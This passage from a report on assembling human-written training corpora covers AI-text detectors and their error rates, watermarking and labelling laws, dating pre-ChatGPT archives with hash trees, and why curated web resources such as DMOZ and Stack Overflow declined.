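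Pangram is a classifier. Its developers fine-tune a language model on labelled human and synthetic texts until it can predict the label of a new text. It can learn to use particular words as cues. Shan and colleagues found that "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as common.

In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) measured how much a language model had changed human texts when editing them, then trained a detector to predict the amount of change from the edited version alone. Its scores run from 0 for human-written text to 1 for fully generated text. Open Pangram is one of the models they released. Shan and colleagues treated scores below 0.16 as human and above 0.63 as generated, with edited text in between, but a curator can choose other limits. A lower limit removes more edited text but also more human text.

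General-purpose chatbots can now detect machine-written text too. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with a single prompt on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of fully generated texts, the same share as the commercial detector Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 trusted human texts in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but the result hardly favours the company, since it shows that a competitor can match its product with a prompt.

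### Error rates in practice

Detection rates vary a lot from test to test. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports average detection rates of 97.3 percent for the commercial Pangram 4 and 81.8 percent for an open EditLens model across nineteen sets of fully generated text. On one set of generated peer reviews, the same detectors caught only 76 and 65 percent. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 71 percent of AI text in languages other than English, while open Pangram caught 36 percent. Tests by the research group Epoch AI show that deliberate evasion lowers detection rates further.

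The best detectors now very rarely raise false alarms. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of bilingual pages, even though the researchers had set its cut-off to give a 1 percent false-alarm rate on clean test texts. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them.

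The most accurate detectors are expensive to run on a whole crawl. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents averaging 751 words at $376 with Pangram 4.1 and $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. An average Common Crawl snapshot has 1.59 billion pages long enough to classify, so checking them all at those rates would cost about $600 million with Pangram or $43 million with Sol, though many pages are shorter than 751 words and would cost less. Open Pangram has no fee per document, but at the speed Visokay and colleagues measured, about 30 texts a second, one copy would take about 20 months to check a snapshot and a hundred copies would take about six days. A leading developer could probably afford Sol, while a volunteer project would have to use an open detector or check a much smaller collection.

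### What remains after filtering

The synthetic share of the text that passes a filter is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose a detector with 95 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false-positive rate is used to filter 1,000 pages, 240 of them synthetic. It misses 12 synthetic pages and keeps 752 of the 760 human ones, so 1.6 percent of the remaining 764 pages are synthetic. If the sensitivity is only 70 percent, it misses 72 synthetic pages, which make up almost 9 percent of the pages that remain.

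The table repeats the calculation with measured rates. For pages without English, it uses an assumed false-positive rate of 1 percent, the rate Visokay and colleagues used to set the cut-off.

| Pages and detector | Synthetic before | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Synthetic after | Human share of discarded pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pages, strong detector (example) | 24% | 95% | 1% | 1.6% | 3% |
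| All pages, weak detector (example) | 24% | 70% | 1% | 8.7% | 4% |
| English-only, open Pangram | 32.8% | 72% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 11% |
| Bilingual, open Pangram | 20.2% | 72% | 28.5% | 9.0% | 61% |
| No English, open Pangram | 17.0% | 36% | 1% | 11.6% | 12% |
| English-only, Pangram 4.1 | 32.8% | 97% | about 0% | 1.4% | about 0% |

The last row is optimistic because its error rates come from cleaner texts than those in a web crawl. The sensitivities also come from tests on fully generated text, while the prevalence figures include edited text. Desai and colleagues found that even the best chatbot recognised only 81 percent of texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose. In some of those texts, the model had changed about 2 percent of the words. Lenient corpus rules could allow such lightly edited texts, but under strict rules there would be more text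 left to remove than the table suggests.

The difference between 1.6 and 8.7 percent can greatly affect training. In the regression formula by Dohmatob and colleagues, the error that more data cannot remove is proportional to the square of the synthetic share. If the remaining synthetic text is as flawed as what was removed, the strong filter in the example cuts that error to about 1/230 of its original size, while the weak one cuts it only to about an eighth.

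A second detector helps only to the extent that it catches pages the first one misses, so running the same detector twice does not help. On RAID, a large benchmark of generated English text, open Pangram and Binoculars each missed about 28 percent of the generated text. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same text about 8 percent of the time. Visokay and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between the misses, which raises that figure to about 13 percent. Discarding every page that either detector flags also discards the human-written pages that either one flags by mistake.

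Choosing a cleaner source can help as much as using a better detector. On .gov pages, where the prevalence of synthetic text is about 5.8 percent, the weak detector from the example would leave 1.8 percent, nearly as good as the strong detector's result on the whole web. However, government pages cover a narrow range of subjects and styles.

### Whose writing the filter removes

Open Pangram's errors affect bilingual pages most. A curator who used it would discard more than a quarter of the human-written bilingual pages, and most of the discarded pages would be human-written. This loss is serious in languages with little text online, where a few discarded sites might contain much of what people have published. Among pages with English text, open Pangram wrongly flagged 12.9 percent of those on the most central domains, where AI text is least common, compared with 9 percent in the middle group.

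Early detectors were especially likely to wrongly flag text by people writing in a second language. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48 to 76 percent of English essays by non-native speakers. Better training data seems to have solved much of this problem, at least for some products. Pangram reports a false-positive rate of 0.02 percent on longer texts by non-native writers and zero on the essays from the 2023 study. These are the vendor's own figures for English, and they are weak evidence about open detectors or other languages.

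Excluding AI-edited text from a corpus means losing more human text, because the curator has to act on detector labels such as "mixed" as well as "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tests two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI", but their error rates rose when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels, and the rise was large for Pangram.

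Rare kinds of text are also at greater risk when synthetic text is scarce. If 5 percent of a collection is synthetic, and a detector catches 95 percent of it but wrongly flags 9 percent of human texts, about 64 percent of the flagged texts will be human. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) makes this argument against a competitor, and it applies to any detector with a high false-positive rate. A random false alarm does little harm to a large corpus, though it can lose an accused author a prize. Systematic mistakes are worse for a corpus because they remove the same kind of writing every time.

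### Detectors on realistic Wikipedia edits

Most tests of detectors use articles that a model wrote from a one-line request. Wikipedia's editors are more likely to use a model for one paragraph or a summary of an existing article. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on text of this kind in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese.

Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025) built *WETBench* on Wikipedia text from before ChatGPT, which they had collected for an earlier benchmark. Six models produced machine-written counterparts for three tasks. In the first task, the model used retrieved sources to write the opening paragraph of a section or continue a paragraph that a person had begun. The other two tasks were to summarise an article in an introduction of about the usual length and to rewrite a biased passage in neutral language. The benchmark has 152,910 machine-written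 texts.

Four ready-made detectors, including Binoculars, were more than 93 percent accurate on whole articles that GPT-4o wrote from a simple request. Their accuracy fell to between 47 and 73 percent on the editing tasks. The tests used equal numbers of human and machine texts, so guessing would have been about 50 percent accurate.

Training a detector on the specific task helped a lot. Two classifiers that Quaremba and colleagues trained this way were right 83 to 92 percent of the time on paragraphs and summaries, but only about 65 percent of the time on single neutralised sentences. Single sentences offer little evidence, and the model has usually kept much of the original wording. On whole neutralised paragraphs in English, accuracy rose to 80 percent.

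Classifiers trained on simple generated articles did not transfer well to the editing tasks. In English, none exceeded 73 percent, whereas a classifier trained on the editing tasks averaged 90 percent across all the test sets, including news and reviews. This seems to be because the simple articles contained easy clues, such as section-heading symbols, that do not appear in a paragraph an editor would paste into Wikipedia. Classifiers trained on one editing task also transferred poorly to another, so a useful detector would need training examples of many kinds of edit.

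Even 85 percent accuracy is too low for automatic removal. If a detector misclassifies 15 percent of both human and machine texts, and 5 percent of new paragraphs are machine-written, 77 percent of the paragraphs it flags will be human-written. The detector could still help a volunteer decide which edits to read first.

These results probably understate what the best detectors can do now. Quaremba and colleagues did not test Pangram or any of the chatbots that Desai and colleagues used in their later study, and some of the later study's datasets include Wikipedia text and light edits. But its near-perfect scores on fully generated documents do not resolve the problem examined in *TSM-Bench*, because an encyclopedia receives many short passages that mix human and machine wording.

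### Marks that the generator adds

A company that runs a language model can also add a statistical watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's choice of words. A detector can then look for this pattern instead of guessing from style. One of the best-known systems is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2024 and uses in its Gemini chatbot.

A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns. SynthID-Text uses a secret key and the last few tokens to give every possible next token a value of 0 or 1, as if by coin toss. It then draws several candidates using the model's usual probabilities and runs a knockout tournament, in which a 1 beats a 0 and ties are broken at random. The values change with the preceding tokens, so no word is favoured everywhere and readers don't notice the bias.

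The simplest version has one round and two candidates. If the candidates are different tokens, the winner has a 1 about 75 percent of the time, because it has a 1 whenever at least one candidate does. A person who writes without the key will choose tokens with a 1 about half the time. Anyone with the key can recalculate the values and take their average. Over 100 tokens, human text will usually average between 0.4 and 0.6, and text from this simple watermark about 0.75. The full system runs more rounds, each with its own set of values, which strengthens the signal.

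The watermark is weak where the model has little choice of words. If both candidates for the capital of France are "Paris", the tournament cannot change the result. Short answers and fixed phrases therefore carry little evidence of the watermark, and editing weakens it in longer texts. Google tested the system on about 20 million Gemini responses and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings. A larger obstacle to wider use than quality is that a curator would need a working detector for every company's watermark.

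Laws now require some, but not all, machine-written text to be marked. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. The Act set a start date of August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027. A separate rule requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

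China's labelling rules took effect on September 1, 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI output, including text, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. A user may ask for output without the visible label after accepting responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. Copying a paragraph does not copy the file's metadata, so the hidden label is of little use to someone who later finds the text on a web page.

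California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio. It does not cover text, so it will not help with a text corpus. The state legislature moved the act's starting date from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

A watermark that a reliable detector can read is good evidence that a model generated the text, but a missing watermark is not evidence that a person wrote it. Text generated before a company adopted watermarking has no mark, and neither does the output of many current models. Hans and colleagues point out that watermarking requires full control over the generating model, which a developer gives up by releasing the model for anyone to download. If half the synthetic pages in a crawl carried a readable mark, removing the marked pages would reduce the synthetic share only from 24 percent to about 14 percent.

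## Archives from before November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. If an independent party copied a text before that day, the text almost certainly did not come from a modern language model, because few people outside AI laboratories were using one. A curator can check the date of the copy without a detector, and the check works as well for a two-line forum post as for a novel. It also stays reliable as models get better at imitating people, while detectors may not.

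Researchers already rely on a text's date as evidence that a person wrote it. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses 34,925 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* published between 2009 and 2018, and assumes that people wrote them because the period ends four years before ChatGPT. AlphaNeural lists a dataset of English web pages from a late-2021 crawl, intended as human-written text. Its filters check length, stray characters and language but not authorship, so the crawl date is the only evidence that people wrote the pages.

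The cut-off does not have to be exact. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses an index of about 600 billion tokens, limited where possible to text from December 2022 or earlier. Its Reddit posts therefore include a month when people could already paste in ChatGPT's answers. But Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text was still spreading very slowly then, so the extra month adds very little of it.

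### Machine text that is older than ChatGPT

Language models wrote some of the text from before November 2022. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019 and began offering GPT-3 to selected customers in 2020, and by 2021 marketing firms were selling writing tools built on it. A cautious curator can exclude everything written after 2018, losing nearly four years of text, or accept some contamination. The amount is probably very small, since Pangram 4 flagged almost none of the pre-2022 web pages in the study by Visokay and colleagues.

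Template bots have left far more text in some collections. A template bot inserts each row of a table of facts into the same fixed sentences, such as "X is a species of beetle that Y described in Z". One of these programs, Lsjbot, had written a million short Wikipedia articles by 2013, and it wrote most of the Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes an open collection of the same name that has 6.1 million Cebuano documents, more than it has in Italian. They average 98 words, and Lsjbot presumably wrote most of them. A detector trained to recognize chatbot text may well miss such text, but a curator can remove it using Wikipedia's page histories, which show which account created each article.

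Common Corpus also has 68 billion tokens of text that software generated from facts people entered in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. One line reads "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary".

Machine translation is harder to remove because it reads like ordinary prose and often carries no label. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues that found machine-generated text, including translations, in C4, a widely used web corpus. For years before ChatGPT, site owners also used programs that swapped synonyms in copied articles so that search engines would treat them as new. Quality filters catch the clumsier spam, which repeats lines or phrases, but probably miss many other examples.

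### What exists

Common Crawl is by far the largest dated source. It has crawled the web since 2007 and, according to *FineWeb* by Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models and datasets, now releases a snapshot every month or two, each with 200 to 400 tebibytes of raw page text. Hugging Face extracted the main text from English pages, filtered it and counted the tokens in each snapshot. The 88 processed snapshots from summer 2013 to October 2022 add up to about 14.1 trillion tokens.

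That figure counts many pages several times because Hugging Face removed duplicates within each snapshot but not between them. Developers who remove duplicates across all snapshots get a few trillion tokens of English.

Two openly licensed collections are smaller but better documented. Common Corpus has about 2 trillion tokens, of which 886 billion come from old books and newspapers and 283 billion are computer code. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*) assembled the Common Pile from 30 sources. After filtering, it has 1.8 terabytes of text, or about 460 billion tokens at the four bytes per token that their figures imply. The training set made from it has a trillion tokens, the figure Langlais and colleagues give for the Common Pile itself, because it repeats many of the sources up to six times.

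*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent release of library books. It contains 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library that Google scanned in a project that began in 2006.

| Collection | Tokens | Period | Recorded for each document | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, English pages in FineWeb | 14.1 trillion, with repeats | Crawls from 2013 to October 2022 | Web address, time of crawl, original archive file | Open licence for the collection, but not for the pages |
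| English Wikipedia dump, August 2022 | Probably under 14 billion | To August 2022 | Title, time and author of the latest edit, hash | Creative Commons, with credit and the same licence for adaptations |
| Project Gutenberg, English books | 5 billion | Mostly old books | Title, author, date of release on the site | Mostly public domain |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion | Several centuries, to 2024 | Identifier, licence, language; date where known | Public domain or open |
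| Common Pile, filtered | 460 billion | Several centuries, to 2024 | Source; creation date for most sources | Public domain or open |
| Institutional Books | 242 billion | Mostly 1820 to 1920 | Library barcode, catalogue entry, scan quality, rights status | Public-domain books under non-commercial terms |

The Wikipedia figure of about 14 billion tokens is an upper limit because Kandpal and colleagues obtained them in late 2024, two years after the cutoff, from Wikipedia and seven related English-language sites.

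Adding the rows together would count some text twice, because the Common Pile includes books from Project Gutenberg and Common Corpus includes Wikipedia. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits the text. Cargnelutti and colleagues counted Harvard's whole scanned collection with the tokenizers of five models and got totals from 248 billion to 311 billion tokens.

Common Corpus and the Common Pile both contain text from after ChatGPT's release. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of the unfiltered Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. In its selection of openly licensed web pages, 14 percent of the words come from crawls made after the release. The researchers left out datasets of model-generated text for legal reasons, but did not screen ordinary pages for machine authorship. A curator can remove the later material from sources that include creation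 dates.

### How to prove a date

A file's own date stamp doesn't prove its age, so a curator who wants to establish when a collection existed can use hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 64-character fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.

Publishing a separate fingerprint for every document would be clumsy, so the curator combines them in pairs until only one is left. Cryptographers call the result a hash tree, or Merkle tree. The following example has four documents, A to D, and uses three-digit numbers in place of real hashes. Let the hashes be 412, 87, 655 and 230, and let the rule for combining a left-hand hash x with a right-hand hash y be

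combined hash = last three digits of (7x + 3y).

- A and B give 7 × 412 + 3 × 87 = 3,145, so their combined hash is 145.
- C and D give 7 × 655 + 3 × 230 = 5,275, so theirs is 275.
- These two give 7 × 145 + 3 × 275 = 1,840, so the top hash is 840.

The curator sends 840 to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs all of it with its secret key. The curator then publishes the signed result.

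Years later, a developer buys document C and wants to check that it was in the original collection. The curator supplies two numbers with it, D's hash (230) and the combined hash of A and B (145). The developer hashes C to get 655, combines it with 230 to get 275, and combines 145 with 275 to get 840, which matches the published number. If someone had altered C so that its hash became 656, the same steps would have given 861.

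The developer never sees A, B or D, so a publisher can prove the age of one article without disclosing the rest of the archive. The proof also stays short as the collection grows, since doubling the number of documents adds only one hash. Hugging Face puts the April 2024 crawl at 2.7 billion pages, so proving that it included a particular page would take 32 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

The toy rule provides no security because a forger could easily find another document that leads to 840. With SHA-256, the weak point is the timestamp, since a dishonest service, or someone who stole its key, could sign a false date. A curator can reduce this risk by getting timestamps from several services, or by printing the top hash in a newspaper that many libraries keep.

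### Why a new hash cannot prove an old date

A hash timestamped in December 2026 proves that the file existed by then, but it can't prove that the file existed in 2021. Anyone could have a model write a blog post today, date it "March 2021", and hash it together with a thousand real posts from that year, and the post would still pass every step of the check.

To date the post to 2021, a curator needs a copy or record that somebody else made at the time, such as a page in a Common Crawl snapshot, a capture in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a printed book in a library, or a hash published in 2021. Common Crawl's archive files include a hash of each page, and Wikipedia's dumps include one for each revision, so a curator can check a file from elsewhere against them. These hashes use SHA-1, an older algorithm, and in 2017 researchers made two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.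 But their method requires control over both files, so a forger cannot use it to match a page that someone else wrote years ago.

Existing corpora differ in how well they meet this standard. The *PNAS* abstracts came from a March 2026 copy of OpenAlex, a database of scientific papers, so their dates rest on the database's records. The risk is small because anyone can check a sample against library copies of the journal. The 600-billion-token index also includes student essays that its builders recovered from Wayback Machine captures made between 2018 and 2022. A capture from the time is better evidence than a database date for a website, because the owner could have rewritten every page since.

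Hashing an old archive now is still worthwhile because it makes later tampering detectable. If a curator hashes and timestamps the August 2022 Wikipedia dump in 2026, nobody can add a page to it in 2030 without changing the hash. Detecting changes made before the 2026 timestamp requires comparing the dump with other people's copies.

### Errors and gaps in old text

Scanning introduces errors that no author made. Cargnelutti and colleagues scored Harvard's scans with two measures of text quality. Both scores averaged about 88 out of 100 but varied widely between volumes. Most prose is readable, but page numbers and running heads end up in the middle of sentences, and tables often become unusable. Kandpal and colleagues removed badly scanned documents instead of repairing them. Their filters reduced one collection of pre-1929 books from 74 to 46 gigabytes.

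Langlais and colleagues repaired scans with a language model built on Meta's Llama 3. The model rarely changes words that are already correct, but they acknowledge that on badly damaged pages it can act as "a synthetic rewriting tool". A newspaper page from 1890 may therefore contain sentences that a model composed in 2024, and readers could not tell this from the page's date. Harvard's release avoids the problem by including the original scanned text beside a tidied version. A corpus with strict rules should always keep the uncorrected text.

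Copyright skews the open collections towards old books. About 37 percent of the volumes in Harvard's scanned collection date from 1880 to 1910, and another 32 percent have no usable date. Few books published between 1930 and the arrival of the web are free to copy, so an open corpus has far more Victorian books than postwar ones. Old books also contain racist and sexist language that developers may not want a model to learn.

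The skew between languages is just as large. Common Corpus has 78 times as many tokens of Latin (36 billion) as of Hindi (0.46 billion), though hundreds of millions of people speak Hindi and almost nobody speaks Latin. Web archives are better balanced but still weighted towards English. *fineweb 2* (2025), from Denmark's digital agency, Digst, puts Hugging Face's companion dataset for other languages at almost 3 trillion words. The first 96 snapshots gave about 15 trillion tokens in English, or roughly 11 trillion words, although the two datasets treat duplicates differently.

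Hugging Face releases FineWeb under an open licence, but as Kandpal and colleagues explain, such a licence applies only to the collection, and the people who wrote the pages keep their copyright. Licence labels on individual documents can also be wrong, since people repost copyrighted work under licences they have no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues left out OpenAlex for this reason, while Langlais and colleagues used it to find most of their scientific papers. Harvard's books are out of copyright, but users have to accept non-commercial terms to download them.

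Duplicates are a smaller problem than they seem. Cargnelutti and colleagues found that 3.8 percent of Harvard's volumes were near-copies of others, and listed them so that users could decide what to do with them. Hugging Face had planned to remove duplicates across all its snapshots, but found that models learned better when it removed them within each snapshot separately. Duplicates matter more for estimating size, because a corpus of 14 trillion tokens with many repeats contains much less than 14 trillion tokens of distinct human writing.

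Old collections can also disappear or change. Langlais and colleagues list several datasets that went offline after legal complaints, including Books3, a large collection of books that developers had used for training. Hugging Face removed some domains from FineWeb after a legal notice. In May 2024 it also reprocessed 11 snapshots, including several from 2022, because of a software error. It keeps the earlier versions, but two people who say they used "the January 2022 crawl" may have different text. An archive is safest when several institutions in different countries hold copies and have all published the same top hash.

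### Old text with new facts added

An archive from 2022 doesn't cover later events or include words coined since. One reply is that this hardly matters, because a developer could use old text to teach a model the language and supply recent facts separately, either by training it on databases and official records or by giving it documents when a user asks a question.

There is probably enough old text for this. FineWeb's older snapshots contain 14.1 trillion tokens of English, close to the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3, and developers can add to this by rephrasing the text (see "How much human text new models need"). Openly licensed text alone supports only smaller models. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens from the Common Pile, and it beat similar models with the same training budget on more than half of the researchers' tests. It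 did well on academic knowledge and programming but worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

New facts are also easy to add. Software generated the Wikidata sentences in Common Corpus from a database, and the same method would work for election results. Developers can label such text as synthetic because they know its source.

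A developer who uses only older snapshots may lose some performance, at least for small models. Hugging Face found that models learn better from some snapshots than from others, and for training runs under 550 billion tokens it recommends three from between November 2023 and April 2024, all after ChatGPT's release. The newer pages may be more relevant to the test questions, the crawls may be cleaner, or some chatbot text may help a model on such tests.

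Databases also can't replace recent writing when a developer needs the writing itself. A dictionary entry can define a new slang word, but it won't show who uses the word, in what tone, or which older word it is replacing. The reply therefore seems right for plain facts but not for current usage or opinion. To cover those, a curator would have to add new human-written text to the archive every year, and a text's date can no longer show that a person wrote it.

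## Why earlier human-curated web resources lasted or closed

Adding new human-written text to an archive every year takes people willing to keep choosing and checking it. Volunteers and companies have run large collections this way since the 1990s. Few set out to exclude machine-written text, because there was little of it at the time, but they faced other problems that a human text corpus would also have, such as spam, too few active volunteers, and owners who lost interest.

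### DMOZ, a directory run by volunteers

In the 1990s many people found websites through directories, which sorted sites into categories and included a short, human-written description of each. Yahoo ran the leading one. According to *RIP DMOZ* (Sullivan, 2017), critics thought Yahoo had too much power and made it too hard for sites to get listed. In June 1998 two engineers, Rich Skrenta and Bob Truel, launched a rival directory edited by volunteers. The browser company Netscape bought it within months, and AOL then bought Netscape. The directory's official name became the Open Directory Project, but most people called it DMOZ, after its web address, directory.mozilla.org.

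DMOZ had about 100,000 listings when Netscape took over and a million by October 1999. The second million took ten months, the third fifteen months and the fourth two years. By April 2013 it had 5.17 million, only 1.2 million more than at the end of 2003. By October 2015 the total had fallen to 4 million.

Volunteers had to apply to become editors, and DMOZ rejected most applicants. New editors usually got one small category and could ask for more once they had done good work there. Editors were unpaid, but they could list their own sites if those sites met the guidelines.

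DMOZ's front page advertised the number of people who had ever been editors, which was far higher than the number still working. Dynamoo (2002), in *What does it take so long to get listed in DMOZ?*, a post on a forum for website owners, gave the official total as 53,359 and guessed that about 5,000 were active. With 3.8 million sites listed, that meant about 760 sites per active editor, compared with 71 if everyone in the official total had been active. To recheck every site once a year, each active editor would have had to check about two a day, in addition to adding new sites. WebWorkshop, a site about search-engine marketing, later reported that of 69,412 advertised editors, about 10,000 could still edit and about 3,000 were actively building the directory. DMOZ's own figure for August 2006 was about 7,330 active editors. The counts probably differ because they are based on different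 definitions of "active", but in all of them active editors made up a tenth of the advertised total or less.

Sites submitted to the Open Directory Project (ODP) waited in a separate queue for each category. About 200 senior editors could work anywhere, but most editors could work only in their own categories and could not help with long queues elsewhere. According to WebWorkshop, site owners caused many of the delays by choosing the wrong category. The 2002 guide *Submitting to the ODP* warned that a queue could stand untouched for a long time if its editor disappeared. The project's guidelines did not guarantee any site a place, and some editors preferred to look for good sites themselves instead of working through submissions from people who wanted publicity.

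A listing was valuable to those people because search engines ranked a page higher if other sites linked to it. By September 2006 more than 500 websites were republishing DMOZ's data, so one approval could bring many links. Spammers bought up expired web addresses that DMOZ still listed. Website owners also accused editors of favouring their own sites and keeping out competitors. DMOZ set up a public system for reporting abuse in 2003 and removed editors who broke the rules, but it discussed these cases in private, so outsiders could not judge how common self-dealing was. Critics often pointed to Topix, a news site that Skrenta ran. It had more than 17,000 listings in October 2007, although DMOZ told people in its guidelines to submit a site to only one category.

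DMOZ's main server failed on October 20, 2006. Visitors could still see an old copy of the directory, but editors were locked out for two months. Search Engine Roundtable's *Open Directory Project (DMOZ) Coming Back From the Dead?* (2006) reproduced the December 18 notice that editing had resumed. Public submissions reopened in mid-January, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *DMOZ Is Accepting Submissions Again* (2007).

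AOL announced on February 28, 2017 that it would close DMOZ two weeks later. It gave the editors no reason and did not answer questions from the technology site Motherboard. DMOZ went offline on March 17, three days late, according to Search Engine Land's *DMOZ has officially closed after nearly 19 years*.

The editors could carry on because the data were public and, since 2011, had been under a Creative Commons licence that let anyone reuse them with credit. The previous licence had required users to keep checking for updates and to stop using old versions, which would have been awkward after a closure. MediaPost's *DMOZLive.com Preserves A Piece Of AOL DMOZ History* (2017) describes how an outside company used the public data files to put a copy online within days. The editors' own successor, Curlie, took longer. A reader's comment on gHacks' *Dmoz Directory to shut down on March 14, 2017*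 (2017) dates its working launch to August 2018. However, the licence did not bring new volunteers or an audience, and a university librarian, in *Does the Open Directory Project in its current form still deserve a link*, found parts of Curlie neglected.

### Three explanations for the end of DMOZ

Sullivan blames search engines. Google, founded in the same year as DMOZ, could search every page on the web and still put useful results first, which had been the main advantage of a human-edited directory. But DMOZ added nearly four million listings during Google's first five years, and Google published a directory based on DMOZ data until July 2011. Search engines must have hurt DMOZ slowly, by drawing away its readers, and that competition cannot explain why DMOZ closed in 2017 rather than 2012.

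AOL's withdrawal explains why DMOZ closed in 2017. The editors were still working, the site had received a new interface the year before, and volunteers began looking for other servers as soon as they heard the news. AOL had also been cutting DMOZ's funding and staff for years. But growth had slowed long before 2017, and it is hard to blame AOL for that when the early growth also happened under its ownership.

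The slow review process fits the earlier dates best. Website owners were complaining about delays by 2002, and each million listings took longer to add than the last. Users at the time counted about 35,000 new listings in April 2005 and about 2,500 in June 2007. But a slow directory can stay online for years at little cost, so slow reviews alone would not have closed DMOZ.

Search engines were probably the main reason that web directories disappeared. DMOZ, Yahoo's directory and Zeal had different owners and review systems, and all three failed as search improved. Yahoo, unlike DMOZ, paid its reviewers, and it charged commercial sites for a review, eventually $299 a year. It still closed its directory in December 2014, more than two years before DMOZ closed. Zeal was a volunteer directory that required new members to pass a quiz. Its owner, LookSmart, lost its largest customer when Microsoft's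 MSN dropped LookSmart's listings in 2004, and closed Zeal in 2006. DMOZ's slow queue probably limited how useful it could become before it closed, and AOL decided when to close it. The dates cannot show whether editors left because readers had gone or readers left because the editors could not keep up.

A search engine can replace a list of links, but it does not establish who wrote the pages it finds, so it would not compete with a corpus in quite the same way. The submission queue would be a more direct problem, especially if contributors could earn money or links by getting text accepted.

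### Two encyclopedias that did not last

Google opened Knol in July 2008 as a collection of articles by named authors, who could share the advertising income from their pages. Authors could write competing articles on the same subject. Knol attracted some expert writing but also a good deal of copied and promotional text, and Google announced its closure in November 2011. Authors could export their work to a blogging system, and the default licence allowed others to copy it. Paying authors and displaying their names was therefore not enough to keep a collection going, though Google was closing many other small products at the time.

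A group of Wikipedia editors launched Veropedia in 2007. Its editors chose good Wikipedia articles, had any faults corrected on Wikipedia itself, and kept a fixed copy of each approved version. They hoped to pay for the site with advertising, but it closed in early 2009 with about 5,800 articles. Wikipedia had the same corrections and hundreds of times as many articles, so readers had little reason to visit Veropedia. A curator of human-written text could also approve fixed versions, but would need buyers who want the approval itself.

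### Stack Overflow and the fall in questions

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, opened in 2008. Anyone can join, and users earn reputation points when others vote for their posts. The points bring privileges such as editing other people's posts, but no money. The investment company Prosus bought the site for $1.8 billion in June 2021.

Stack Overflow received 207,204 new questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). The yearly totals can be used to estimate how much of the fall came before ChatGPT.

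| Year | New questions | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | −15% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −28% |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so nearly all of that year's Stack Overflow questions predate it. The yearly total had already fallen by about 848,000 from its 2016 peak, which is 41 percent of the whole decline to 2025. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* dates the start of the decline to about June 2020, while the newsletter's later *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates it to about 2014. Both dates are defensible, since the monthly record was set in 2014 and the total rose again briefly during the pandemic.

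The decline sped up sharply after 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, the yearly number of questions fell by about 8 percent a year. Three more years at that rate would have brought it to about 1.05 million in 2025. Even the steeper rate of 2020 to 2022, about 15 percent a year, would have left about 820,000, more than seven times the actual number. The count leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably a little larger.

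Chatbots are the most likely cause of the faster decline. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study of Stack Overflow in the months after ChatGPT's release. Questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,672 a month. People were apparently taking common questions to a chatbot and unusual ones to Stack Overflow. New text is most useful for unusual questions, so this shift could have helped a human corpus, but the whole site now receives fewer questions in a month than the increase in that study. In 2023, Stack Overflow had predicted that AI would create more programmers, who would bring new questions to the site.

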